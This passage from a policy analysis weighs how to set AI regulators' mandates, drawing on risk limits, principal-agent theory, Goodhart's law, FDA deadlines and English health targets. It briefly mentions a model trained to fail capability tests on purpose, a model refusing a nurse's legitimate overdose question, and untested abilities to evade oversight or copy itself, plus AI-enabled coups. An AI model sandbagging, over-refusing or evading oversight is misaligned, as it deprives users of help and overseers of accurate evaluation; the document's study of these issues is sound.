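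The draft also treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills a billion. A careful drafter would set lower probability limits for larger disasters, and would have to decide which deaths count as caused by AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm that comes directly from developing or using a system, including harm by criminals, and perhaps leaving out indirect effects such as harm to workers who lose their jobs.

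Koessler and colleagues compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which are abilities that oblige a company to add safeguards. A capability threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, while a risk threshold would limit how far the model could raise the chance of a biological attack. They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Regulators or companies would decide how much risk to accept, analysts would trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and the capability threshold would be set at the ability where the risk became too high without further safeguards. They want the risk estimates to inform these decisions but not to settle them automatically.

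Companies already work mainly with capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them as the basis of the safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, takes a similar approach. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, in tiers based on model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. It must allow a safety margin and may not go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different risks.

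A few researchers have tried to estimate the missing probabilities. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, linked those quantities to AI systems' scores on hacking tests. A computer simulation then combined the estimates, taking their uncertainty into account.

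A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a model works. Suppose 100 groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $100 million a year. If AI raises the four inputs to 150 groups, three attacks, 8% and $12 million, the expected loss is $432 million a year. No input rises by more than 60%, but together the increases more than quadruple the expected loss.

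The uncertainties multiply too. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine. The loss with AI could then be anywhere from $48 million to $3.9 billion. A legal limit of $1 billion would be well inside that range, so the company and the regulator could each defend an estimate on whichever side of the limit they preferred.

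### Dividing the limit among developers

To enforce a national limit, the regulator has to divide it into limits for each company. If five developers share a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 equally, each is allowed a risk of 1 in 50,000. If all five stay within their limits, the total risk cannot exceed the national limit, even if the companies' accidents tend to happen together.

A sixth company with the same allowance would raise the total to 1.2 in 10,000. To keep within the limit, the regulator would have to cut each company's share to 1 in 60,000 or refuse the newcomer a licence. Foreign models could also reduce the domestic companies' shares. If foreign models alone posed a risk of 1 in 20,000 to the country, they would use up half the national allowance, and each of the five domestic companies would have to halve its risk to 1 in 100,000.

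The regulator could avoid this by limiting only the risk that each company adds, but then it has to decide what the world would be like without the new model. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company is allowed to assume that its rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, its own release appears to add little risk. Every company could reason the same way, and the total risk could rise substantially without any company breaching its limit.

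### Proof from experience

Suppose the regulator wanted to show from the accident record alone that the yearly rate of catastrophe per system was below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of no accidents in n system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the regulator needs enough accident-free system-years to bring that chance down to 5% or less. For p = 0.0001, this takes 29,956 system-years, and in general it takes about three divided by the rate.

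| Rate to rule out | Accident-free experience needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 3,000 system-years |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 system-years |
| 1 in 50,000 a year | 150,000 system-years |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

Five developers running one frontier system each would need 6,000 years to accumulate 30,000 system-years. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

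A developer running a million copies of a model would accumulate 30,000 system-years in eleven days if each copy counted as a separate system. But the copies are identical, so they share any flaw, and eleven days without an incident would show little about a weakness that nobody had yet tried to exploit. The experience would also be of limited use once the developer replaced the model with a more capable one.

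So nobody will be able to prove from experience that frontier AI meets a limit like this one. That alone doesn't rule out a limit, because nuclear and aviation regulators could not get such proof either when they adopted theirs. They relied on estimates built up from parts, and the case for a limit on AI risk depends on whether anyone can build comparable estimates.

### Whether uncertain estimates should bind anyone

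In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) doubts that anyone can soon estimate the level of AI risk. He points out that nuclear assessors study a limited set of accidents, those that damage the core, whereas AI could in principle do anything a human mind can do. To estimate the risk from biological weapons alone, an assessor would need to know which weapons AI could help with, how much it would help each kind of attacker, and whether safeguards would hold against theft of the model. There are no records to consult because the systems of concern don't exist yet. Karnofsky thinks solid answers could take decades, or might come only once the dangerous systems exist.

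A hypothetical panel of two experts illustrates the problem for a binding limit. One puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the limit in the illustrative draft. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is exactly 1 in 10,000. The regulator would be far out of compliance or right at the limit depending on which average it used. The NRC faced a milder version of this question and chose ordinary averages, which give the most weight to the highest estimates. In AI, where experts disagree far more, that choice would let one very worried expert decide the result.

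Defenders of explicit numbers reply that somebody is already deciding how much risk to accept. A company that releases a model might be accepting, in Koessler and colleagues' example, a 0.01% higher chance that someone will obtain a biological weapon. If it never states the figure, the risk is just as large, but the public can't object to it. Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

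This reply is strongest when officials use the numbers to compare options. If all of a regulator's estimates were ten times too low, it would still be right to conclude that a safeguard which cut the estimated risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 did more good than one which cut it to 1 in 2,000. In 1987 the NRC's advisers defended its goals on similar grounds. They accepted that nobody could calculate risks precisely, but thought that regulators would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the estimates than without them.

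This argument is weaker when a risk estimate decides whether a company may sell its product, because the tenfold error then matters a great deal and the company has a reason to underestimate the risk. Goodhart's law would apply to the estimate even though the limit refers to real harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate separate steps of an attack so that none of them controls the final answer. A regulator whose mandate was a risk limit would face the same temptation, so another body would need to estimate the risk, just as the Bank of England doesn't compile the inflation figures it is judged on.

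Koessler and colleagues agree with the critics that risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for a decision, so they would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. An evaluator can test whether a model completes a hacking task, and the result is much less uncertain than any estimate of how many people will be hacked. Karnofsky, writing from the critics' side, reaches a similar conclusion. He favours if-then commitments, under which a company promises particular safeguards if a model shows a particular ability. He expects early versions to be rough and wants companies to revise them often, which suggests that a legislature should leave the thresholds to the agency rather than write them into the statute.

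A capability threshold can substitute for a risk limit only while the other factors that affect risk stay roughly the same. The same model becomes less dangerous if hospitals and power companies improve their defences, and more dangerous if more criminals learn to use it. Thresholds that companies set without estimating the likelihood of harm may also permit much more risk in one field, such as hacking, than in another, such as biology.

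The thresholds also apply to one model at a time, although the risks add up. Suppose a model just below the threshold poses a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. Five such models together pose a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the national limit in the illustrative draft. If 15 more appear, the total rises to 4 in 10,000 even though every company has complied. The agency would have to lower the capability threshold to bring the total back down, and it would need an estimate of the risk to work out how far.

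## How a single measure leads an agency to neglect other harms

Suppose a legislature finds a workable target for its AI regulator, perhaps a limit on how much help frontier models can give to someone building a biological weapon. The regulator's staff will also have other harms to deal with, and the more time they spend on the target, the less they will have for those. Central banks had this problem before 2008, when they kept inflation close to target and paid too little attention to financial stability. Economists have a general model of this trade-off, which helps show when a strong target does more harm than good.

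### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of linking pay to pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The usual economic models of incentives could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave the worker only one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure.

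A bonus for the measured task draws effort towards it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, the unmeasured task loses out. The employer can't reward work that it can't measure, so the only way to encourage that work is to pay less for the measured task. For two tasks, the best bonus per unit of measured work is:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × s) / (1 + noise)

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The variable s is the amount of effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The noise term grows with the error in the measure and with the worker's dislike of an unpredictable income.

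In an invented case, the measure is perfect, so the noise term is zero, and B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If the tasks don't compete, s is zero and the best bonus is 3, the full value of the work. If each extra unit of measured work takes half a unit from the other task, the best bonus falls to 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. With the same trade-off but a B₂ of 6, the best bonus is zero, so the employer should pay a flat salary even though it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

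The formula assumes that people do some unmeasured work without extra pay, as most teachers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure how carefully the builder works. They prove that the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality if a job done without any care is worthless and the builder can switch effort freely between speed and care.

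A published target can motivate a regulator much as a commission would. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes an experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin. Researchers published a report that ranked 24 hospitals on the quality of their care, reported privately to the managers of a second group, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the published report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. They didn't lose patients because of the report, but their managers were worried about the hospitals' reputations. The Governor of the Bank of England's open letters also rely on reputational pressure.

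### How much the neglect can cost

An invented agency has 10 units of effort. It spends *a* units on a harm it can measure and *b* units on one it can't, and the harm it averts is:

harm averted = 6√a + 8√b

The square roots mean that the first units of effort spent on either harm do the most good. At the best split, the agency gains nothing by moving a little effort in either direction, which happens when 3/√a = 4/√b. That gives 3.6 units to the measured harm and 6.4 to the unmeasured one. The table compares this split with others, then repeats the comparison with the 8 lowered to 2, so that work on the unmeasured harm achieves much less.

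| How the agency spends its 10 units | Harm averted, weight of 8 | Harm averted, weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the measured harm | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 8 on the measured harm, 2 on the other | 28.3 | 19.8 |
| Even split | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Best split | 31.6 (3.6 and 6.4) | 20.0 (9 and 1) |

An agency that cares only about its target ends up in the first row. With a weight of 8, it averts only 60% of the harm it could have averted, and an even split of effort does almost as well as the best split. With a weight of 2, the narrow agency does better than one that divides its effort evenly, and the two do equally well at a weight of about 2.5. So the choice of mandate depends on how much of the unmeasured harm the agency could prevent. Even a terrible harm would have a low weight if the agency could do nothing about it.

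If the drafter doesn't know the weight, wrongly choosing the narrow mandate is a bigger mistake than wrongly choosing an even split. If the weight is 8, the narrow agency averts 12.3 less harm than the agency that splits its effort evenly. If the weight is 2, it averts only 1.1 more. With these numbers, the narrow mandate is the better choice of the two only if the drafter is more than 92% sure that the weight is 2.

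The second row of the table shows the effect of a weaker reward. If the legislature makes the target a little easier to meet, so that the agency can spare two units for the unmeasured harm, harm averted rises from 19.0 to 28.3 when the weight is 8. This increase is nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement.

The example favors broad mandates by assuming that the first hours spent on an unmeasured harm are very productive. An agency that doesn't understand the harm might achieve nothing in those hours. The example is also slightly unfair to narrow mandates, because public servants who care about their work would probably spend some time on other harms unless the target took up the whole day.

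### Neglect, gaming and Goodhart's law

*Neglect* happens when people working honestly shift their effort away from harms that nobody measures, whereas *gaming* happens when someone improves the number without improving the outcome. For example, an AI regulator is neglecting chatbots if it moves its staff from studying them to running sound tests of models for biological risks. A company that trains its model to fail those tests on purpose is gaming them. An auditor can catch gaming by checking the figures, but can't catch neglect this way because the figures are accurate.

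In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of English health targets, Bevan and Hood (2006) point out that a minister who is told only that an organisation met its target can't know which of four things happened. Everything may be fine. The organisation may have met the target at the expense of work that nobody measured. It may have met the target literally but defeated its purpose, or it may have missed the target and altered the data. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for both the second and the third.

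Goodhart's law applies to both neglect and gaming. Goodhart originally remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from an outcome. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Why the measure misleads | Example |
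|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A very good score is partly luck | The model with the best safety score this year does less well on a second set of questions |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary values but not extreme ones | Refusing more dangerous requests makes a model safer, until it also refuses a nurse who asks about overdoses |
| Causal | Something else causes both the measure and the outcome | Careful companies have long safety manuals and few accidents, but a careless company that writes a long manual is still careless |
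| Adversarial | People exploit the measure | A company trains its model on the test questions |

Only the last form requires anyone to act in bad faith. In the regressional case, if half the variation in scores is luck, a model that scores 10 points above average is typically only about 5 points better than average. A regulator that rewarded high scorers would therefore be disappointed on average even if every company were honest.

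Bevan and Hood also describe two effects of targets in Soviet factories. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible manager would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. A uniform target avoids the ratchet but creates a *threshold effect*, in which weak performers improve until they meet the standard while strong ones can let their work slip to the same level. An AI regulator could face both effects. If it halved serious incidents in its first year, the legislature might demand another halving, which would give the regulator a reason to improve more slowly.

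### Drug-review deadlines

In the early 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took years to review new medicines. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to meet deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. They stayed above the deadline partly because some applications need more than one round of review. The FDA had good reason to try to meet the deadlines, even though no law forced it to, because the fees would lapse unless Congress renewed them every five years.

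The speed of a review is easy to measure, but its thoroughness is much harder to observe, and mistakes may take years to appear. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, looked for such mistakes. It found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The paper then compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

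In the figures they first published, the odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind that the FDA requires on a label, were 4.4 times as high. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which is compatible with anything from a slight increase to a very large one.

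The FDA challenged the data and the team issued corrected figures, so the original ratios are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found the same bunching, and again found more withdrawals, warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

The deadlines may not have caused all of these problems. Reviewers can approve easy applications early, so the drugs left until the last two months may have been riskier to begin with. But the hardest applications would often run past the deadline, and the comparison group also included drugs approved late. This explanation is therefore less convincing, though still possible.

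The deadlines may have been worth having even if they led reviewers to miss some dangers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved well over 100,000 years of life by getting useful drugs to patients sooner. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000. For the invented agency, these estimates would put the weight on the neglected harm closer to 2 than to 8. But the estimate of losses covers only dangers serious and visible enough to get a drug withdrawn, so it would leave out a lesser side effect that nobody connected with the drug.

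A regulator with 60 days to review each frontier model would probably face similar pressure in the final week, and it would have even less experience of which mistakes to look for.

### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001 the British government gave hospitals in England an annual rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on waiting times. It later extended the ratings to ambulance services and other health organisations. The government published the results and expected the managers of failing organisations to answer for them. Bevan and Hamblin report that six of the 12 hospitals that received no stars in the first year lost their chief executives.

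Waiting times fell sharply. Bevan and Hood report that 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments in 2002, but only 5.3% did by the spring of 2004. They also compared England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments had targets but did not rank hospitals or punish managers in the same way. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned hospital treatment had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

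There is strong evidence that the targets reduced waiting in England. Because waiting times might have fallen anyway, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland, which had run very similar health systems until 1999. They estimated that the English regime cut the number of people waiting over six months by about 20%, and the number waiting 12 months or more by close to 60%. They also accounted for differences in resources, since health spending may have grown faster in England.

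Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. At such a service, recorded response times spiked at eight minutes, with few just after it. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said the same.

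One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight as a result. The hospital was seeing new patients faster, so an audit of its waiting times would have found nothing wrong. Clinical incident forms filled in by staff revealed the cases.

Bevan and Hamblin's figures for ambulances, which cover 31 or 32 services in each year, suggest the same pattern on a larger scale. The most important target was to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. The standard for less urgent calls, which counted for much less in the ratings, was to reach 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 minutes in rural ones.

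| Year | Services meeting the eight-minute target | Services meeting the standard for less urgent calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 13 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 18 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 13 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 11 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 7 (April to September) |

In the period covered by the last figure, the standard for less urgent calls was no longer a target. Some of the rise in the middle column is doubtful because of the "corrected" times, but some of the fall in the right column may have been sensible. An ambulance sent to one call can't answer another at the same time, and the government believed that meeting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 heart attack patients a year. If the people who waited longer mostly had minor injuries, the services were right to neglect them a little.

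Researchers who have looked for wider damage disagree about how much there was. Propper, Sutton and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, that waits fell "without apparent reductions in other aspects of patient care". *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, from the health economics research institute OHE, describes a study of 161 English hospital trusts in which shorter waits were associated with more patients returning to hospital within 28 days. That suggests some hospitals freed beds by sending people home too soon. But shorter waits were also associated with larger improvements in patient-reported health, so other hospitals may have become more efficient.

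All these studies can check for side effects only where someone kept usable records, and neglect is most likely where records are missing. The follow-up by Propper and colleagues is good evidence that the targets didn't damage the care that hospitals recorded but didn't emphasise. It is weaker evidence about harms such as the delayed eye appointments.

The four-hour target also shows that what looks like gaming can bring real benefits. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes a large spike in departures just before the limit in 2011 to 2013, with more than 10% of patients leaving the department in the last ten minutes. Researchers estimated what waits would have been without the target and concluded that the target cut the average wait by about 20 minutes. It also raised hospital admissions by about 12%, and doctors may have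 admitted some patients with minor problems only to stop the clock.

The target nevertheless reduced deaths. Among the patients it affected, the chance of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The gains were largest for conditions in which delay is dangerous, such as sepsis and stroke, and the researchers found none for several cancers. This is the pattern one would expect if shorter waits were the cause. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published version of the research, estimates that the target cut waits by 21 minutes.

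Weakening a target has drawbacks too. Wales adopted the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but did not rank its service or threaten its managers. When the Welsh service missed the target of 75%, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%. Bevan and Hamblin argue that a system that gives nobody a reason to game it probably won't be taken seriously enough to improve anything. They recommend keeping the pressure and adding ways to detect gaming, but better detection wouldn't have helped the eye patients.

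### Which AI harms have usable tests

Among the harms from AI, the misuse of models for hacking and biological weapons is the easiest for regulators to test for. A tester can give a model a computer system with a known weakness and see whether the model breaks in. For biology, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44%. Neither kind of test measures harm itself, because a model that can answer a virologist's question may still be little use to a novice with no laboratory. But a regulator can repeat the tests on every new model before its release and compare the results.

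Discrimination can be measured, but differently. An auditor can send a hiring system two copies of the same CV, one under a typically white name and one under a typically black name, and see which gets the interview. The result applies only to that system and that job. The same model might behave differently when a bank uses it to assess loans, so the regulator would need many small audits, most of them after release, and would have no single score.

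Companies do relatively little of this work. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers and outside evaluators report about effects such as bias and environmental impact. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly. In interviews, developers indicated that they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulator required them, which is neglect in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. The UK's AI Security Institute has excluded bias from its work, so a developer that wants to satisfy the Institute has no extra reason to examine it.

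Dependence on chatbots is harder to measure because it develops in people over weeks or months. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation but let them decide how much to talk, so the study could not establish whether heavy use led to loneliness, loneliness led to heavy use, or both. A regulator could run a set of hacking tests in less time than a study like this takes.

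No test of a model could show how far AI is concentrating power. A regulator can count a company's chips or measure its market share, but the danger lies in what the company, or a government, might do with them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might not need their cooperation. The clearest evidence of the risk might come only when it was too late to act.

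The gradual loss of human influence is even harder to measure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to consider people's interests, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. No single model would be responsible, so every model could pass its tests while the harm grew. Statisticians publish the share of national income that goes to workers, which might serve as a rough proxy, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

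Some important abilities can in principle be tested but are missing from widely used benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Matteo Prandi and colleagues sorted nearly 200,000 questions from these benchmarks according to risks recognised under European AI rules. None of the questions concerned a model's ability to evade human oversight or to copy itself. Companies and government institutes run separate tests for some of these abilities, but a regulator that based its target on the benchmarks would leave the abilities out.

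Supporters of a narrow mandate can accept all this and still prefer it. A biological attack could kill millions of people, and the regulator can look for that risk now. Equality and competition authorities already deal with discrimination and monopolies, so they may prevent those harms even if the AI regulator neglects them. Both points suggest giving the unmeasured harms a low weight, in which case the narrow agency does well.

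The argument is fairly strong for discrimination, but weaker for dependence on chatbots and for gradual loss of influence, which few existing regulators have a clear duty to prevent. How easy a harm is to test for also doesn't indicate how large it is. Hacking is easy to test because the tasks have definite answers. Gradual loss of influence may be a small problem or the largest of all, and nobody can yet reliably estimate its size.

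Better tests could reduce the problem, and a regulator with skilled staff would be well placed to develop them. For example, a study that followed chatbot users for two years might yield a measure that a legislature could use. But a regulator judged only on existing measures has little reason to pay for such a study, because it would have to take the money from work that counts towards its target.

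## What goes wrong when an agency has several unranked goals

The broad draft gives the regulator four unranked duties (public safety, rights, innovation and competition, and national security). Under this draft, the regulator could pay for a long study of chatbot users or ignore those users. It could also neglect any one of its duties for years.

Suppose hackers use a frontier model to shut down several hospitals, and a committee of the legislature summons the regulator's director. She explains that her staff spent the year helping small companies enter the market, which is one of her duties. A year later, a benefits office's AI system turns out to have rejected thousands of eligible claimants. She explains that she moved all her staff to security after the hospital attack. Both answers are true, and the committee can't say she chose wrongly because the legislature never told her which duty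 to put first. It also can't easily tell whether she is a capable director with an impossible job or a poor one using her other duties as an excuse.

### Excuses and the incentive to work

Officials rarely earn bonuses, but many care about their reputations, which affect their promotions and later jobs. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) modelled officials with this motive and found that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives. The damage is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing.

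An invented example shows why fuzziness matters. The public initially thinks a new director is equally likely to be capable or poor. She has two duties and prioritizes one. A capable director succeeds at the duty she prioritizes 80% of the time and at the other 40% of the time, while a poor director succeeds at each 40% of the time.

If the public knows which duty comes first, it can judge the official by that one. Success raises the public's estimate of the chance that she is capable from 50% to 67%, and failure lowers it to 25%. If the public doesn't know which duty she put first, it has to judge her by both results.

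| What the public sees | Chance that the director is capable |
|---|---|
| Success at both duties | 67% |
| Success at one, failure at the other | 54% |
| Failure at both | 25% |

A director who fails at one of her two duties now has a slightly better reputation than when she started. Succeeding at the duty she put first improves her reputation by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 42 points when the public knows her priorities, so if she works mainly for her reputation, she has about half as much reason to try.

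In this example, requiring the director to announce her priorities fully restores her incentive, even though she keeps both duties. The example is therefore a stronger argument against leaving the duties unranked than against having two of them. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole also found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. A biologist who only tests models for biological risks can't blame her results on a competition inquiry, however many duties the agency has.

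### How far effort would have to fall

The invented agency in the previous section averted 6√a + 8√b of harm by dividing 10 units of effort between a measured harm (*a*) and an unmeasured one (*b*). An even split did better than the narrow agency, which averted 19.0 by spending everything on the measured harm, but that comparison held total effort fixed. If a vaguer mandate reduces total effort to T units, an even split averts:

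harm averted = 14√(T/2)

This equals 19.0 when T is about 3.7, so the broad agency could lose 63% of its effort before doing worse than the narrow one. If its effort fell in line with the director's incentive in the reputation example, from 10 units to about 5.4, the broad agency would still avert 23.0.

If the unmeasured harm has a weight of 2 instead of 8, an even split of effort is worse than the narrow mandate even before any effort is lost. The best split, which puts nine-tenths of the effort into the measured harm, also becomes worse than the narrow mandate after a small loss, once total effort drops below 9 units.

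A fall of 63% would be equivalent to the whole staff working less than two days a week. Idleness on that scale seems unlikely, but an agency can also waste effort, for example by arguing about priorities or abandoning half-finished projects whenever the director changes her mind. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, by the policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, found that American federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, partly because staff were unsure of their agency's priorities. This supports the direction of the effect but is weaker evidence of its size, because agencies with many programmes may have harder jobs.

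Better evidence would come from an agency whose mandate changed while its budget and powers stayed the same. Researchers could count the inspections each inspector completed, or the staff hours spent on each decision, before and after the change, and compare the trend with that of a similar agency whose mandate did not change. They would need to count work on all the agency's duties, because staff might do more of one kind of work only by doing less of another. The English hospital studies show that strong targets can cut long waits considerably, but the studies don't separate new effort from effort that managers moved from other work.

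### Neglect under a broad mandate

The even split is also an assumption. In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of multiple tasks to government. He argued that agencies with several goals will do too little about any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. In his account, this happens even when officials want what the legislature wants and no industry has captured them, because legislators, who control budgets and can call officials to unpleasant hearings, have to judge agencies by the results they can see.

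Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law required it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, and wildlife and fish. Some observers have accused the Service of putting timber first. The logs that leave a forest are easy to count, but Biber notes that rare animals are often secretive and hard to find. If these observers are right, the Service gave wildlife a lower priority even though the law named it as a purpose.

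It also matters whether the goals conflict. Under the broad draft, testing models for hacking ability would serve both public safety and national security. But a test that delays a model's release conflicts with the duty to support innovation. Biber's theory predicts that the regulator would give too much weight to the delay, because the company can say exactly how many days it lost while nobody knows how many attacks the test prevented.

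Lobbying would also push the regulator to favor AI companies. A company that loses money from a delay has a strong reason to complain to legislators. People who might gradually lose influence to AI systems have no trade association, and most of them don't know they are at risk. If the regulator had an unranked duty to support innovation, it could give in to the company and accurately describe this as part of its job.

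The table shows what happens in the invented agency if the unmeasured harm has a weight of 8 and the broad mandate leads to an uneven split.

| Share of effort on the measured harm | Total effort below which the broad agency does worse than the narrow one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 units |
| 80% | 4.5 units |
| 95% | 6.2 units |

If the broad agency drifted to 95% but kept all 10 units of effort, it would still avert more harm than the narrow agency. If its effort also fell to 5.4 units, it would avert just under 18, compared with the narrow agency's 19.0. The case against the broad draft is therefore strongest when both problems occur, and the legislature might not notice either.

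### Regulators that promoted the industry they policed

Legislators have broken up agencies most often over the conflict between helping an industry and restraining it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs, because a 1954 law required it to develop civil nuclear power and to protect the public. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of playing down government researchers' doubts about whether emergency cooling would work in an accident. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Commission, moving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a separate agency.

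Much of the NRC's staff came from the old Commission, and attitudes changed more slowly than the agency's structure. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated.

Congress made a similar change in aviation in 1996. That May, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said that the Federal Aviation Administration had been too eager to help new low-cost airlines. Later that year, Congress removed the agency's duty to promote the industry. But Biber quotes the federal code as it stood in 2000, which still required the agency's head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", and he continued to count the agency among those with conflicting goals.

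The most disputed case is the Minerals Management Service, which both enforced the rules on offshore oil companies and collected royalties from them. Government Executive's *Mission Fissures* (2010) reports that critics had complained about this combination for years. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a leak of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later the Department of the Interior decided to break up the Service, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, said that its "three distinct and conflicting missions" of enforcement, energy development and revenue collection had to be divided.

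In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan doubts the common claim that competing missions undermined the regulators of American finance, offshore drilling and the Fukushima nuclear plant before their disasters. He argues that combining regulation with other work can still be better than separating them.

Biber points out that every federal agency has several goals, if only because general laws on matters such as the environment and public records apply to all of them. An investigator who looks for conflicting missions after a disaster will therefore nearly always find some. If 90% of agencies had serious conflicts, about 90% of failed agencies would have them even if the conflicts did no harm.

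The offshore case also fits the official explanation imperfectly. The Service already kept royalty collection in a separate division in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast (though one division handled both leasing and safety). The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the Service was doing exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up drilling permits. If so, a regulator with safety as its only goal would have faced the same expectations. It would have had a better reason to refuse, but those members could still have cut its budget.

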